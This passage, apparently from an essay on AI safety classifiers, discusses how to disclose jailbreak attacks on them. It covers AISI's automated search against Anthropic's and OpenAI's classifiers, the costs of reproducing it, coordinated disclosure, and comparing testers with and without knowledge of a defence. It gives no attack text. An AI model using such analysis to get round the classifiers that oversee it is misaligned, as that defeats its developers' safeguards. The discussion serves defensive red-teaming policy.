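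Both methods need classifiers that make different mistakes, but transfer is a reason to expect them to share many. As with combined classifiers, different training data or access to the guarded model's activations might help, but the developer would then be doing much of the work of retraining.

### What withholding details buys

Researchers hide details of their attacks, just as companies hide details of their defences. When AISI announced its automated search against Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers, it withheld some details of the algorithm and did not release the code or any working attack text. It had given both companies the results before publication.

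This probably deterred some people, because the expert labour costs far more than the $330 of queries. An expert needed several weeks to reproduce the search. Assuming three 40-hour weeks at $100 an hour, the labour would have cost $12,000, about 36 times as much as the queries. Published code would remove most of that expense for everyone. Withholding the code gives the companies time, which is valuable if they use it to improve their monitoring.

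The protection lasts only until someone else finds the method or leaks it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, make a related point about software, that the vulnerability is the flaw itself, not the particular attack someone has found. Hiding the attack leaves the flaw for others to discover. They accept that hiding a well-built system's design can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy because it can give the developer a false sense of security and keeps outsiders from finding faults.

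The second drawback of secrecy is easy to underestimate, because a company can't count the reports it never received. Kerckhoffs made a similar argument when he defended his decision to publish ways of breaking ciphers. He thought officers would keep making blunders until they had learned to break ciphers themselves. But Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's observation that open code is safer only if people study it and the developers fix the flaws that turn up.

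Software companies have settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the developer privately and publishes after a delay that allows for a fix. This suits classifiers less well because, while a software patch can remove a flaw completely, a retrained classifier may still miss variants of the attack, which people can make from a published example. It therefore seems reasonable to publish how often an attack worked, what access it needed and what it cost, but to keep its text private for longer than a software researcher would.

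### Testing in confidence

A company can also show its secrets to outside testers who agree not to reveal them. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers details of every defence in the system. Testers who know the design don't have to spend time rediscovering it, and their findings better predict what would happen after a leak. Carlini and colleagues add that robustness against an attacker with full knowledge implies robustness against one with less, but not the reverse. This holds only if the testers use their knowledge well. In the digit experiments, the attack that used the classifier's own weights made one defence look stronger than it was.

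A company could measure how much its secrecy helps by testing twice, once with testers who have only an ordinary user's access and once with testers who also have the weights, scores and rules. Suppose the first group needs 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak. If the second group needs 90, secrecy adds little and the company loses little by being more open. If the second group needs two, the defence depends almost entirely on a secret, and the company should have a replacement ready. The two MELON tests made this comparison for one defence. Anthropic's bounty programmes gave testers the general design, and OpenAI built special configurations for the UK AI Security Institute, but neither company has published such a comparison.

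Confidential testing brings in fewer people than publication does, and the company usually chooses them. If the company also controls what they may publish, customers and governments have to rely on its account of the results. Private evidence also made the Fable 5 dispute hard for outsiders to judge. Testers could keep the working attacks confidential and still be free to publish their success rates, hours of work and level of access, since these would not tell an attacker how to repeat the attacks.
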